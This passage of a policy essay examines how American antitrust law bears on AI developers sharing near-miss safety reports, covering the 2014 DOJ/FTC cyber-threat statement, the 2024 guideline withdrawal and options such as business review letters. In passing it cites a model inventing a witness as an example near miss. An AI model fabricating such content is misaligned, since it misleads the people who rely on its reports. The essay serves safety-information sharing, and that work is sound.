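American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and competitors that meet regularly to exchange private information attract suspicion. The Congressional Research Service lists fear of breaking antitrust or privacy laws among the reasons firms withhold security information.

Most near-miss reports should carry little risk. If developer A tells developer B that an agent found a password in a test file, B learns how to run a safer test but learns nothing about A's prices. The risk grows if A adds that it has postponed the agent's launch by three months. B could then delay its own product or raise its price, knowing that customers had no alternative. An agreement between A and B to delay their launches together would be more dangerous, even if both wanted more time for safety work.

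The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning would cover many AI near misses, but the statement is about threats to computer networks, and a model inventing a witness is not obviously such a threat. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law has a similar limit.

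In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. The withdrawal left developers with less official advice on arrangements that go beyond cybersecurity, but it did not make sharing illegal or cancel the 2014 statement.

The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law, though it doesn't explain how. An independent body could receive the reports, remove launch dates, prices and spare computing capacity, and send members only the technical lesson. The version that Kolt and colleagues would send to competitors leaves out much of the commercially sensitive material. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. A favorable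 letter would not bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators, but it would make it harder for a company's lawyers to cite antitrust law as a reason to share nothing.
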